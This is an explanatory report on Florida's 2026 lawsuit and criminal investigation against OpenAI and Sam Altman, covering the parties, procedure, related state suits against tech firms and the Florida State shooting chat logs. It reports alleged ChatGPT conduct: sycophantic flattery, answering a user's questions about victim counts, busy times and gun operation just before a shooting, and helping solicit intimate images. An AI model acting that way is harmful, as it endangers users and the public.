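# Florida's Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT

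## The parties, the product and the law behind the case

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He filed the suit in the state circuit court for Highlands County, in south-central Florida. The Florida Attorney General's Office described it as the first state-led suit against the company in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Florida accuses OpenAI of selling ChatGPT as safe, including to children, while knowing that it could encourage suicide and violence. The state wants money and court orders that would change how OpenAI runs the product. The 83-page filing opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental-control policy, Florida Phoenix reported in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida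 argues in lawsuit* (2026). The first numbered paragraph, which reads only "Not so," disputes that policy.

In December 2026 the case is back in Highlands County, after OpenAI moved it to federal court over the summer and a federal judge returned it in September. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. The main open matter is Uthmeier's September 28 request for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors while the suit goes on (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed it as under deliberation in mid-November, and no report of a ruling has appeared since.

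### The parties

Florida's attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and is elected by voters. Uthmeier brings the suit through his Department of Legal Affairs, which enforces the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's general consumer-protection law. The department's lawyers signed the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) with Ashley Keller and two other lawyers from Keller Postman, a private firm with offices in Coral Gables and Chicago. The state argues that it can sue in Highlands County because ChatGPT reaches all of Florida. It alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users statewide, including thousands in the county, and that tens of thousands of its Florida users are under 13.

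The defendants are Altman and five legal entities that together make up OpenAI. All five are Delaware entities with their main offices in San Francisco. The table shows the role the state assigns to each.

| Defendant | Role, as Florida alleges it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.) | Nonprofit parent; governs the whole organization, sets its safety mission and publishes the written rules for how its models should behave |
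| OpenAI Group PBC | Main for-profit company; builds, markets and distributes ChatGPT |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Subsidiary of Group PBC; owns the core intellectual property |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | For-profit subsidiary of Group PBC; develops and sells ChatGPT day to day and manages subscriptions |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive; personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release |

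Because Florida sued all five entities, OpenAI probably cannot argue that the entity responsible for safety policy, or the one that collects subscription payments, is missing from the case. Altman's personal liability is a separate question, and Florida did not bring the fraud claim against him.

The layers result from OpenAI's history. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it launched a "capped-profit" arm, which limited investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion shortly afterward. In December 2024, by the state's account, OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose), remove the profit cap and end the nonprofit's oversight. It completed a restructuring in October 2025.

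The nonprofit kept control in 2025, though that account could easily suggest otherwise. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company, a deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware left the foundation in control of the new corporation. The critics object that this control may mean little, since nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. Florida also treats the foundation as the governing entity when it explains why a Florida court has power over the foundation.

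### What ChatGPT is

ChatGPT answers requests, known as prompts, in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, from which a computer calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. OpenAI sets the parameters by training the model. A computer first processes a vast body of text and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Human trainers then write example answers and rate the system's attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters again to make the kinds of answers the trainers preferred more likely.

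This later training makes a text predictor behave like a conversation partner. It can also cause a problem relevant to the lawsuit. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences can develop sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users regardless of truth or safety.

ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question because it generates each reply word by word rather than retrieving a stored one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a 60 percent chance of coming first, about four in ten replies will start with a different word, which can change the rest of the answer. Earlier messages in the conversation also affect the probabilities, as does a change of model. A saved chat is therefore good evidence of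 what one user received on one day, and a harmless answer to the same question a year later does little to disprove it.

ChatGPT's replies also vary because of its memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the feature was on by default. The software saves details from past conversations and supplies them to the model along with the new question, so a reply can refer to a user's job, illness or breakup. Florida's lawyers argue that this draws people further in by simulating a personal connection.

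They also describe ChatGPT as constantly improving by learning from its users, but the model's parameters don't change during a chat. OpenAI can use conversations for later training, and the state alleges that the product's default setting permits this.

Anyone can use a limited version of ChatGPT for free. Subscribers get more computing power, with the amount depending on the tier they pay for. The state alleges that people can also start chatting without an account, and that OpenAI begins collecting their data immediately, before they or their parents have seen any terms of service. That allegation matters for the part of the case about children under 13.

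ChatGPT has run on several models, starting with GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, GPT-4o (released in May 2024), a series built for step-by-step reasoning, and the GPT-5 family, which includes GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, some weeks before Florida sued. The newer models can search the web, read uploaded files and operate a computer. Several of the deaths the state describes involve GPT-4o, but any order against OpenAI would govern the models it offers or builds now, so the state has to connect those deaths to the current models.

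### What the state can do that a family cannot

Relatives of someone who died can sue OpenAI for their own loss, and some have. Such a suit focuses on one death and what led to it. For instance, the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing in federal court and argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company, as Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

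The attorney general sues on behalf of the public and, unlike a family, can seek civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of FDUTPA. A company can commit a willful violation without realizing that it is deceiving customers or treating them unfairly, as long as it ought to have realized this. His office can also ask a court, in the name of the state, to end a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or order. It can challenge years of advertising, product design and data collection in a single case.

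The state must prove different things for each claim. For deception under FDUTPA, it must show a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Florida could meet that test without identifying a particular customer who was fooled by the advertising. Negligence is harder to prove in this respect, because the state must show that OpenAI was careless and that its carelessness caused actual harm. Under strict product liability, the state doesn't have to prove carelessness, but it must still prove a defect and link it to an injury.

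In a civil case, the state usually has to prove each point by the greater weight of the evidence, which means the judge or jury must find it more likely true than not. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to any compensation for harm.

### The separate criminal investigation

Uthmeier is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He first announced an inquiry into the company on April 9, 2026, as Fabbro reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). On April 21, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) that its Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened the criminal investigation. The office's June 1 announcement of the lawsuit mistakenly dates this step to "last month".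 Prosecutors had read the conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman at Florida State. Ikner is charged with killing two people and injuring six, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

The prosecutors' theory rests on a Florida rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said. Because ChatGPT is not a person, investigators are asking whether OpenAI is criminally responsible. They subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and on its cooperation with police. They also asked for organizational charts and lists of employees who worked on ChatGPT.

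To win a conviction in a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the state must meet in its civil suit. Florida could win its consumer-protection claims without charging OpenAI with a crime, and a decision not to prosecute would not end the lawsuit. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the shooting and said it is cooperating with the investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

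### The procedural terms

A complaint opens a civil suit and sets out the alleged facts, the legal claims and the remedies sought. In Florida's complaint, the state's lawyers say they base their allegations about the defendants' public statements on personal knowledge and make all others "upon information and belief", which means the party believes them but has not yet proved them. The complaint has ten counts, or separately numbered legal claims. Four are under FDUTPA, and the others are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

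A motion to dismiss is a defendant's request to end a case early because the facts alleged, even if true, would not make the defendant liable. OpenAI has moved to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State shooting, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a suit survives the motion, the two sides exchange evidence and may go to trial. Florida has asked for a jury in its own suit.

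An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A temporary injunction restrains a party while the case is undecided, and a permanent one comes with the final judgment. Florida asked for permanent injunctions in June and added a request for a temporary one in September. Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that Uthmeier justified the temporary injunction by arguing that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology.

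OpenAI removed the case (transferred it from state to federal court) because the state's claims refer to a federal law on children's privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida then obtained a remand, a federal judge's order sending the case back, on the ground that the federal court lacked jurisdiction, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

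### Chronology

- **April 17, 2025:** A gunman kills two people at Florida State University.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes its restructuring around a public benefit corporation.
- **April 9, 2026:** Uthmeier announces an investigation into OpenAI.
- **April 21, 2026:** Uthmeier announces a criminal investigation and subpoenas to the company.
- **June 1, 2026:** Florida files its complaint in Highlands County.
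- **June or early July 2026:** OpenAI removes the case to federal court in Fort Pierce.
- **July 10, 2026:** Florida asks the federal court to remand the case.
- **September 2026:** News outlets report the remand to state court, the first of them on September 10.
- **September 28, 2026:** Florida asks for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman.
- **Autumn 2026:** OpenAI asks a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State shooting.

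## 2025 to 2026: Florida's attorney general takes on technology companies

Uthmeier had sued at least three other technology companies before he sued OpenAI: Snap, Roku and Roblox. He sued TikTok two weeks after OpenAI, and he also inherited a case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Governor Ron DeSantis appointed him in 2025 to replace Ashley Moody, whom DeSantis chose to fill Marco Rubio's US Senate seat, according to News4JAX's *2026 Voter's Guide* (2026).

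### Snap and the law on minors' accounts

In 2024, Florida's legislature passed HB 3, which bars children under 14 from holding accounts on some social media platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. The law doesn't name the platforms but covers those that use algorithms and at least one feature the legislature considered addictive, such as autoplay or infinite scroll. MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions* explained that the law applies to such a platform only if at least 10 percent of its users under 16 spend an average of two hours a day on it.

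Uthmeier sued Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, under HB 3 and FDUTPA in Santa Rosa County Circuit Court on April 21, 2025. The Florida Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Takes Legal Action Against Snapchat* that Snapchat has four of the five features listed in HB 3 and that Snap had acknowledged in other litigation that the law applies to it. The office also accused Snap of marketing the app as safe for 13-year-olds while knowing that users could easily find pornography and drugs there. Saunders (2025) reported in *Florida targets Snapchat in a lawsuit* that the state expected to bring more enforcement actions soon.

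The two sides then spent more than a year arguing over which court should hear the case. Snap moved it to federal court, where it asked Judge Mark Walker in May 2025 to pause or reject the suit, according to WGCU's *Snapchat snaps back on suit alleging it violated state law* (2025). On August 13, Walker refused to send the case back to state court. He also denied Florida a temporary injunction against Snap because he thought HB 3 was probably unconstitutional, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025).

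Florida appealed to the 11th US Circuit Court of Appeals. Snap argued that the case should stay in federal court under a rule that lets federal officers, and some of those who act for them, move state lawsuits there. Florida's lawyers told the judges in March 2026 that Snap was claiming this status because it runs advertisements for federal agencies, according to *Fla. Asks 11th Circ. To Send Snap Suit Back To State Court* (Bolado, 2026). On October 14, 2026, the appeals court sided with Florida, throwing out Walker's refusal to order Snap to comply and ruling that the case belonged in state court (The Straits Times, *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, 2026). OpenAI used a different argument to move its own case to federal court, where it stayed for only a summer.

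Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, filed a separate suit against Florida in October 2024, arguing that HB 3 violates the First Amendment. Their members include Meta, TikTok and Snap. Walker dismissed the suit in March 2025 because the groups hadn't shown standing, meaning a sufficient stake to sue. They filed again two weeks later and won a preliminary injunction on June 3, according to NetChoice's case history.

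NetChoice argues that platforms can enforce age limits only by collecting identity documents from adults and children, which would give hackers a valuable target. It says the state could instead teach families about existing safety tools and spend more on prosecuting online criminals. Walker objected that teenagers have free-speech rights of their own, writing, "Youth are people, not mere people-in-waiting or extensions of their parents."

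The appeals court paused Walker's injunction on November 25, 2025. The majority considered the law "content neutral", according to WUSF (2025). In response, Uthmeier promised to "aggressively enforce" it (News From The States, *Attorney general will now 'aggressively enforce' social media ban on minors*).

On the same day as the Snap ruling in October 2026, a three-judge panel unanimously lifted the injunction altogether. Courts are most suspicious of laws that single out particular topics or opinions. A law that applies regardless of what people say faces an easier test. It must serve an important interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary. White (2026) reported in *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* that the judges thought HB 3 would probably pass this test, partly because it covers only platforms that children use heavily. The decision concerned only the injunction,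 and the trade groups' suit continues in Tallahassee.

This victory may be of limited help to Florida against OpenAI. HB 3 applies based on a platform's features and its users' ages, regardless of what they post. Much of the OpenAI case concerns the content of ChatGPT's answers, so the company can more easily argue that the state is regulating speech. The ruling is more relevant to Florida's request to keep minors off ChatGPT, because that would also be an age limit. However, none of the ten counts against OpenAI is based on HB 3, so the state would need to justify such a limit under more general laws.

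### Roku, Roblox, Meta and TikTok

Uthmeier opened an Office of Parental Rights in April 2025, according to Orlando Weekly. The office sued Roku, which makes devices and software for streaming video on televisions, in Collier County on October 13, 2025. Florida alleged that Roku collected and sold data about children's viewing and collected recordings of their voices, Bloomberg Government reported in *Florida Sues Roku Over Minors' Data, Voice Record Collection* (2025). The case was the first major enforcement action under the Florida Digital Bill of Rights, a privacy law that took effect in July 2024, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The state also sued under FDUTPA.

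Roku settled in June 2026, agreeing to give parents more control over their children's streaming and data. The engineering work was estimated to cost $25 million, which Roku would spend on its own product rather than pay to the state. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier and Roku Announce Resolution*, the agreement included no finding of wrongdoing and no civil fine. Roku expected to introduce the changes nationwide within twelve months, so a suit under Florida law could affect families in every state.

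The dispute with Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, developed more like the one with OpenAI. Uthmeier's office sent Roblox a civil subpoena about child protection in April 2025 and later opened a criminal investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into children's game Roblox*. The Capitolist reported in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Subpoenas Roblox in Child Exploitation Investigation* that prosecutors gave the company until December 20, 2025, to hand over records on moderation and on how it reports suspected child exploitation. The Florida Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Criminal Subpoenas to Roblox* that it was investigating whether the company's actions, or its failure to act, were "aiding predators". Prosecutors in the OpenAI investigation are likewise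 asking whether a company helped someone else commit a crime.

Florida also filed a civil suit against Roblox in Baker County on December 11, 2025, before the subpoena deadline. According to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Says Roblox Failed to Protect Kids From Predators* (2025), the suit alleges under FDUTPA that Roblox failed to verify users' ages or obtain parents' consent when children signed up, and that predators used the platform to find and abuse children. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Sues Roblox for Misrepresenting Platform's Safety* (2025), the Florida Attorney General's Office also accused Roblox of misleading parents about its safety. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

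The Meta litigation predates Uthmeier. Moody sued the company in federal court in Tampa in October 2023, the same day 33 other states sued it in California, according to WUSF (2023). In December 2024 she sued again in state court in Pasco County, seeking an injunction and civil penalties under FDUTPA. The state alleges that features such as infinite scroll keep children on Facebook and Instagram and can cause psychological harm, according to WUSF (2025).

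Uthmeier continued to pursue Meta in October 2026, when he asked a state court to make the company verify users' ages and limit addictive features. He argued that Meta's recent $17.1 billion settlement with other states' attorneys general proved that it could make such changes, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*. That argument could be useful in other cases, because a company that has agreed to a safeguard in one place has a harder time calling it impossible in another.

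Florida sued TikTok in St. Lucie County on June 15, 2026. The state accuses the company of breaking HB 3 and of telling smartphone app stores that adult material on TikTok was "infrequent" and "mild" when teenagers could see "X-Rated" posts, Bloomberg Government reported in *TikTok Sued by Florida for Showing Minors 'X-Rated' Posts* (2026). It also wants the court to declare TikTok a public nuisance because the company allegedly lets 14- and 15-year-olds join without a parent's consent, according to WUSF's *TikTok is not complying with social media law restricting minors, state says* (2026). At the press conference, Uthmeier said Meta was the only social media company complying with Florida's age limits, the Washington Examiner reported in *Florida sues TikTok for violating state law restricting minors' access to platform*. He was still suing Meta at the time, so he evidently didn't think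 complying with HB 3 was enough to satisfy FDUTPA.

Uthmeier has also opened a civil investigation of the chat platform Discord. His staff subpoenaed records on Discord's age checks, moderation and marketing to children, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Discord over Child Safety Concerns* (Florida Attorney General's Office).

Florida does not appear to have sued Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to customized chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reported that Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, in the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. Florida's claim to be first is therefore correct for OpenAI but not for chatbots in general.

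### What the suits have in common

| Company | Date of state suit | County | Main legal basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | December 2024, under Moody | Pasco | FDUTPA | No final outcome reported |
| Snap | April 21, 2025 | Santa Rosa | HB 3 and FDUTPA | Appeals court has sent it back to state court |
| Roku | October 13, 2025 | Collier | Digital Bill of Rights and FDUTPA | Settled without a fine |
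| Roblox | December 11, 2025 | Baker | FDUTPA | No ruling reported |
| OpenAI | June 1, 2026 | Highlands | FDUTPA, negligence, product liability, fraud and nuisance | Request for a temporary injunction pending |
| TikTok | June 15, 2026 | St. Lucie | HB 3, consumer protection and nuisance | No ruling reported |

Florida has filed each suit in state court under state law, in six different counties. This was a change from Moody's 2023 suit against Meta, which invoked the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a law that requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13 (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2023). Michigan also included COPPA in its 2025 suit against Roku, while Florida sued Roku under state law.

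State consumer-protection laws have practical advantages for an attorney general. According to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026), penalties for each violation can add up quickly when a product has millions of users, and defendants have more trouble moving such cases to federal court. The article also notes the common criticism that broad consumer-protection and nuisance claims could discourage companies from developing products.

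Florida has less specific law to rely on in the OpenAI case than in most of the others. In the Snap and TikTok cases, it can rely on a statute that sets age limits for accounts, and it had a privacy statute to use against Roku. The Roblox suit is closer to the OpenAI suit because Florida is asking a court to apply a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices to a product's safety. If a court ruled on the Roblox claims first, its reasoning could influence the OpenAI case, although a trial judge's ruling in one county wouldn't bind a judge in another.

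Criminal investigations are a less regular part of the campaign. Roblox and OpenAI have both faced one alongside a civil suit, but there is no sign of one against Snap, Roku, Meta or TikTok. It is also unclear whether Uthmeier regularly hires private lawyers. The law firm Keller Postman signed the OpenAI complaint with the state's lawyers, but the office named no outside firm when it announced the Snap and Roblox suits.

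As of December 2026, Florida appears to have received no money from these suits. Its clearest gains are Roku's promised changes and the two appeals court rulings on October 14, which restored its power to enforce HB 3 and its choice of court for the Snap case.

### The 2026 election and the question of motive

Uthmeier ran for a full four-year term while pursuing these cases. President Donald Trump and the state party endorsed him, according to Costeines's *Republican Party of Florida Endorses James Uthmeier for Attorney General*. He had raised $8.26 million by the end of March 2026. He raised $1.91 million in the first quarter of that year, while his Democratic challenger, José Javier Rodríguez, raised $336,000, Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported.

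On November 3, 2026, Uthmeier defeated Rodríguez, a former state legislator and US assistant secretary of labor, as Brutus and Staletovich (2026) reported in *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory*. Rodríguez had promised to investigate Uthmeier's role in the scandal over Hope Florida, a state-backed charity effort. Payne (2026) reported in *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal* that a grand jury had placed Uthmeier at the center of the scandal. Payne also described him as an "aggressive culture warrior" who used his office for attention-grabbing moves, including clashes with the National Football League and Planned Parenthood.

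The timing of the technology suits somewhat supports the suspicion that they served the attorney general's campaign. He sued OpenAI and TikTok about five months before the election and asked for the order against OpenAI's new models five weeks before it. But the companies and trade groups fighting HB 3 have mostly accused Florida of censorship rather than electioneering. Snap said the state was trying to restrict teenagers' speech, and NetChoice called the law a "censorship regime".

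Uthmeier says he is protecting children and the authority of their parents. When he sued Roku, he said, "Parents—not technology companies—direct the upbringing of their children" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier's Office of Parental Rights Files Enforcement Action*). In April 2025, more than a year before the election, he told reporters that the Snap suit was "just the beginning", according to Florida Politics' *James Uthmeier snaps into Snapchat, alleging child predation* (2025).

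Electoral motives alone also don't easily explain the litigation. Moody began the Meta litigation before Uthmeier took office, and other states have sued Meta, Roku and Character.AI over similar concerns. Uthmeier could still have chosen his targets and dates with voters in mind, but that would not affect whether Florida's claims about ChatGPT are true. His victory means that the OpenAI case will not soon pass to a successor who might drop it.

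## April 2025 to May 2026: the Florida State University shooting and the investigations

Shortly before noon on April 17, 2025, a gunman opened fire at the student union of Florida State University in Tallahassee. He killed Robert Morales, the campus dining director, and Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of the food-service company Aramark. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. Fortune (2026) reported that six people were wounded, but Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, gives the number as five in her complaint against OpenAI.

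A year later, the shooting led Uthmeier to open a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and he used the shooting as a leading example in the state's civil suit. The investigation and the suit both rely on messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, many of which are now public. The messages are disturbing, but lawyers for the state and for Joshi have sometimes claimed more than the published text supports.

### The prosecution of Phoenix Ikner

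Ikner has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, according to Newsday. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. Investigators say he used the former service weapon of his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy.

The court first scheduled Ikner's trial for November 2025, then March 2026, then October 19, 2026. His public defender left the case because of a conflict of interest. At Ikner's first in-person court appearance, on May 26, 2026, his new lawyer asked for more time, according to ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time* (2026). The trial is now due in June 2027, according to Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026). As of December 2026, no jury has heard evidence about why Ikner acted or whether ChatGPT influenced him.

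### What the chat logs show

Reporters obtained the messages from the Leon County State Attorney's Office, which is prosecuting Ikner. Dupré's *Warning Signs* credits The Florida Observer with getting them first. The Florida Phoenix received more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024, according to its article in Orlando Weekly.

Ikner asked ChatGPT almost daily about homework, clothes, weight and relationships. He also told it that women hated him, and he repeatedly mentioned suicide. At least three times he asked about Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. In March 2025 he asked about earlier school shootings and whether the attackers counted as terrorists, according to ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026).

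ChatGPT responded to his distress inconsistently. Sometimes it told him it couldn't diagnose him, described the symptoms of depression, and suggested a counselor or a crisis hotline. At other times it answered his questions about suicide much as a search engine would. Joshi's lawyers found only two instances of its standard hotline response.

On the morning of the attack, Ikner asked how the country would react to a shooting at Florida State. He asked how many victims it usually took to attract media coverage, when the student union was busiest and how Florida treats school shooters. He also asked how to operate guns. ChatGPT answered these questions, some in detail. Ikner sent the last one at 11:54, three minutes before the shooting began.

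In the exchanges quoted in the news reports and the two complaints, Ikner never says he plans to shoot anyone, so OpenAI's critics rely on the pattern of his questions. A student might ask any one of them for a harmless reason, but Ikner asked them within a few hours, about his own campus, after months of messages about suicide and mass killers.

### What the lawyers infer from the logs

Florida took most of its quotations from Joshi's complaint, filed three weeks before its own, although state prosecutors had already reviewed the logs. Agreement between the two complaints therefore does not independently confirm their claims. The table compares some of these claims with the messages.

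| Allegation | Published messages |
|---|---|
| Florida: Ikner asked how many people he would need to kill to become notorious | He asked how many victims it usually took to get media coverage, then asked about a shooting at Florida State |
| Florida: minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained the handgun used in the killings | It discussed the handgun that morning, but his last question, at 11:54, concerned a different gun |
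| Florida: asked about the student union, ChatGPT pointed to Friday evenings | The full answer also covered weekdays and was more relevant to an attack on a Thursday |
| Joshi: ChatGPT helped convince Ikner that change can require violence | The two discussed political violence, but the answers that Joshi quotes do not recommend it |

Ikner's interest in publicity makes the state's first claim a reasonable guess about his motive, but the word "notorious" comes from the lawyers. The mistake about the guns matters more, because the state must connect ChatGPT's answers to the deaths. According to Joshi, the gun discussed in the last exchange failed to fire, and Ikner switched to the handgun. In describing ChatGPT's answer about the student union, Florida left out the part that would have helped its case most.

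Joshi also argues that ChatGPT should have recognized the danger from the conversations as a whole. She alleges that any thinking person would have seen an imminent plan to hurt people. Days before the shooting, ChatGPT mentioned that Ikner had recently become a Christian, so it could use at least some information from earlier conversations.

Ikner told ChatGPT about a 15-year-old girl he was talking to online, and it told him the relationship was illegal. When he later mentioned an online girlfriend without giving her age, it helped him ask her for intimate pictures. The Florida Phoenix suggested that ChatGPT had either lost track of the girl's age or treated her as a different person.

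Another exchange is awkward for both sides. After Ikner asked about ammunition, ChatGPT warned him of a danger and asked what he planned to use the ammunition for. The question was sensible, but it came with an offer to recommend a suitable gun or ammunition, so its purpose seems to have been to help him choose rather than to check whether he was a threat.

OpenAI says the information was already public. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT gave factual responses and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan mass shooting*. This is a better defense against the claim that ChatGPT gave Ikner something he couldn't get elsewhere than against the claim that it should have noticed where his questions were leading. On the second claim, OpenAI can argue that the alarming messages are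 easier to pick out of thousands after learning what happened on April 17. A warning system would have to find them beforehand without flagging every student who asks about school shootings.

### The two investigations of OpenAI

Uthmeier announced his first inquiry into OpenAI on April 9, 2026. In a post on X, he accused the company of hurting children, endangering Americans and facilitating the shooting, as Fabbro reported. Uthmeier said subpoenas would follow.

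The criminal investigation began less than two weeks later. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced it on April 21. News organizations reported it that day, which confirms that the office's June 1 press release gave the wrong date for it.

Prosecutors matched the dates in their subpoenas to Ikner's use of ChatGPT. Their request for policies begins in March 2024, the month of the earliest messages released to the Florida Phoenix. They also asked who ran OpenAI and who worked on ChatGPT on March 1, 2024, October 1, 2024, and the day of the shooting. They requested every version of OpenAI's rules on users' threats from this period and the dates of any changes. These records could show which employees were responsible for the rules and what they knew.

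When Uthmeier announced the investigation, he said investigators would look into what people knew, what they designed and what they "should have done", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). He acknowledged he didn't know whether OpenAI was criminally liable.

### What a criminal case would require

Florida's standard jury instruction on aiding and abetting requires that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something meant to assist or encourage it. Giving useful information to someone who later commits murder is not enough to make the helper guilty.

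Florida can prosecute a corporation, but it generally has to prove the company's guilt through the conduct and state of mind of people acting for it. Because ChatGPT is a product rather than an employee, prosecutors would have to connect the crime to people at OpenAI even if a human giving the same answers would be an accomplice. Uthmeier's remark that ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were a person leaves out this step, which may be the hardest.

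Manslaughter by culpable negligence might be a more plausible charge, because it requires reckless disregard for human life rather than an intention that someone die. Uthmeier's interest in what employees "should have done" would fit that charge. Evidence that managers knew ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks and refused to act would be much more damaging than Ikner's messages alone. Prosecutors would also have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that this recklessness caused the deaths, even though Ikner himself decided to shoot.

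In September 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law creating criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, as Espy (2026) reported in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. The proposal suggests he doubts existing law is adequate. The new law would not make a prosecution over the 2025 shooting easier, because the US Constitution bars states from applying new criminal laws to past conduct.

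The investigation was still underway when Uthmeier made the proposal, according to *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026). WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) mentioned the investigation again on September 29. As of early December, there is no report that Florida has charged OpenAI or closed the investigation.

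### Joshi v. OpenAI

Joshi sued in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, 2026. Her complaint names eleven OpenAI entities and Ikner, but not Altman. She could file in federal court because she lives in a different state from the defendants and is seeking more than $75,000. She is suing on behalf of herself, the couple's two children and her husband's estate.

She alleges that OpenAI failed to build a product that would refuse to help plan a crime, alert a human to a specific threat and carry adequate warnings. Her lawyers say OpenAI could have used safeguards such as software that scans answers before users see them and models trained to judge what a user intends. They also argue that ChatGPT was less likely to interrupt or challenge Ikner because OpenAI designed it to keep conversations going.

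In the complaint, Joshi's lawyers anticipate a defense under Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information supplied by someone else. They argue that the law doesn't apply because OpenAI helped create ChatGPT's answers.

Morales's family was also planning a suit in April, ClickOrlando reported. In October, a Pennsylvania woman injured in the shooting sued OpenAI in federal court, according to *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of the suits over the shooting.

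### The killings of two University of South Florida students

Uthmeier widened the criminal investigation on April 27, 2026, to cover the deaths of Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, doctoral students from Bangladesh at the University of South Florida in Tampa. Friends and family last heard from them on April 16. Prosecutors have charged Limon's roommate, Hisham Abugharbieh, with two counts of first-degree murder and related crimes, WUSF reported. He was in jail without bail in late April, according to Axios' *Florida AG probes ChatGPT's role in USF student killings* (2026).

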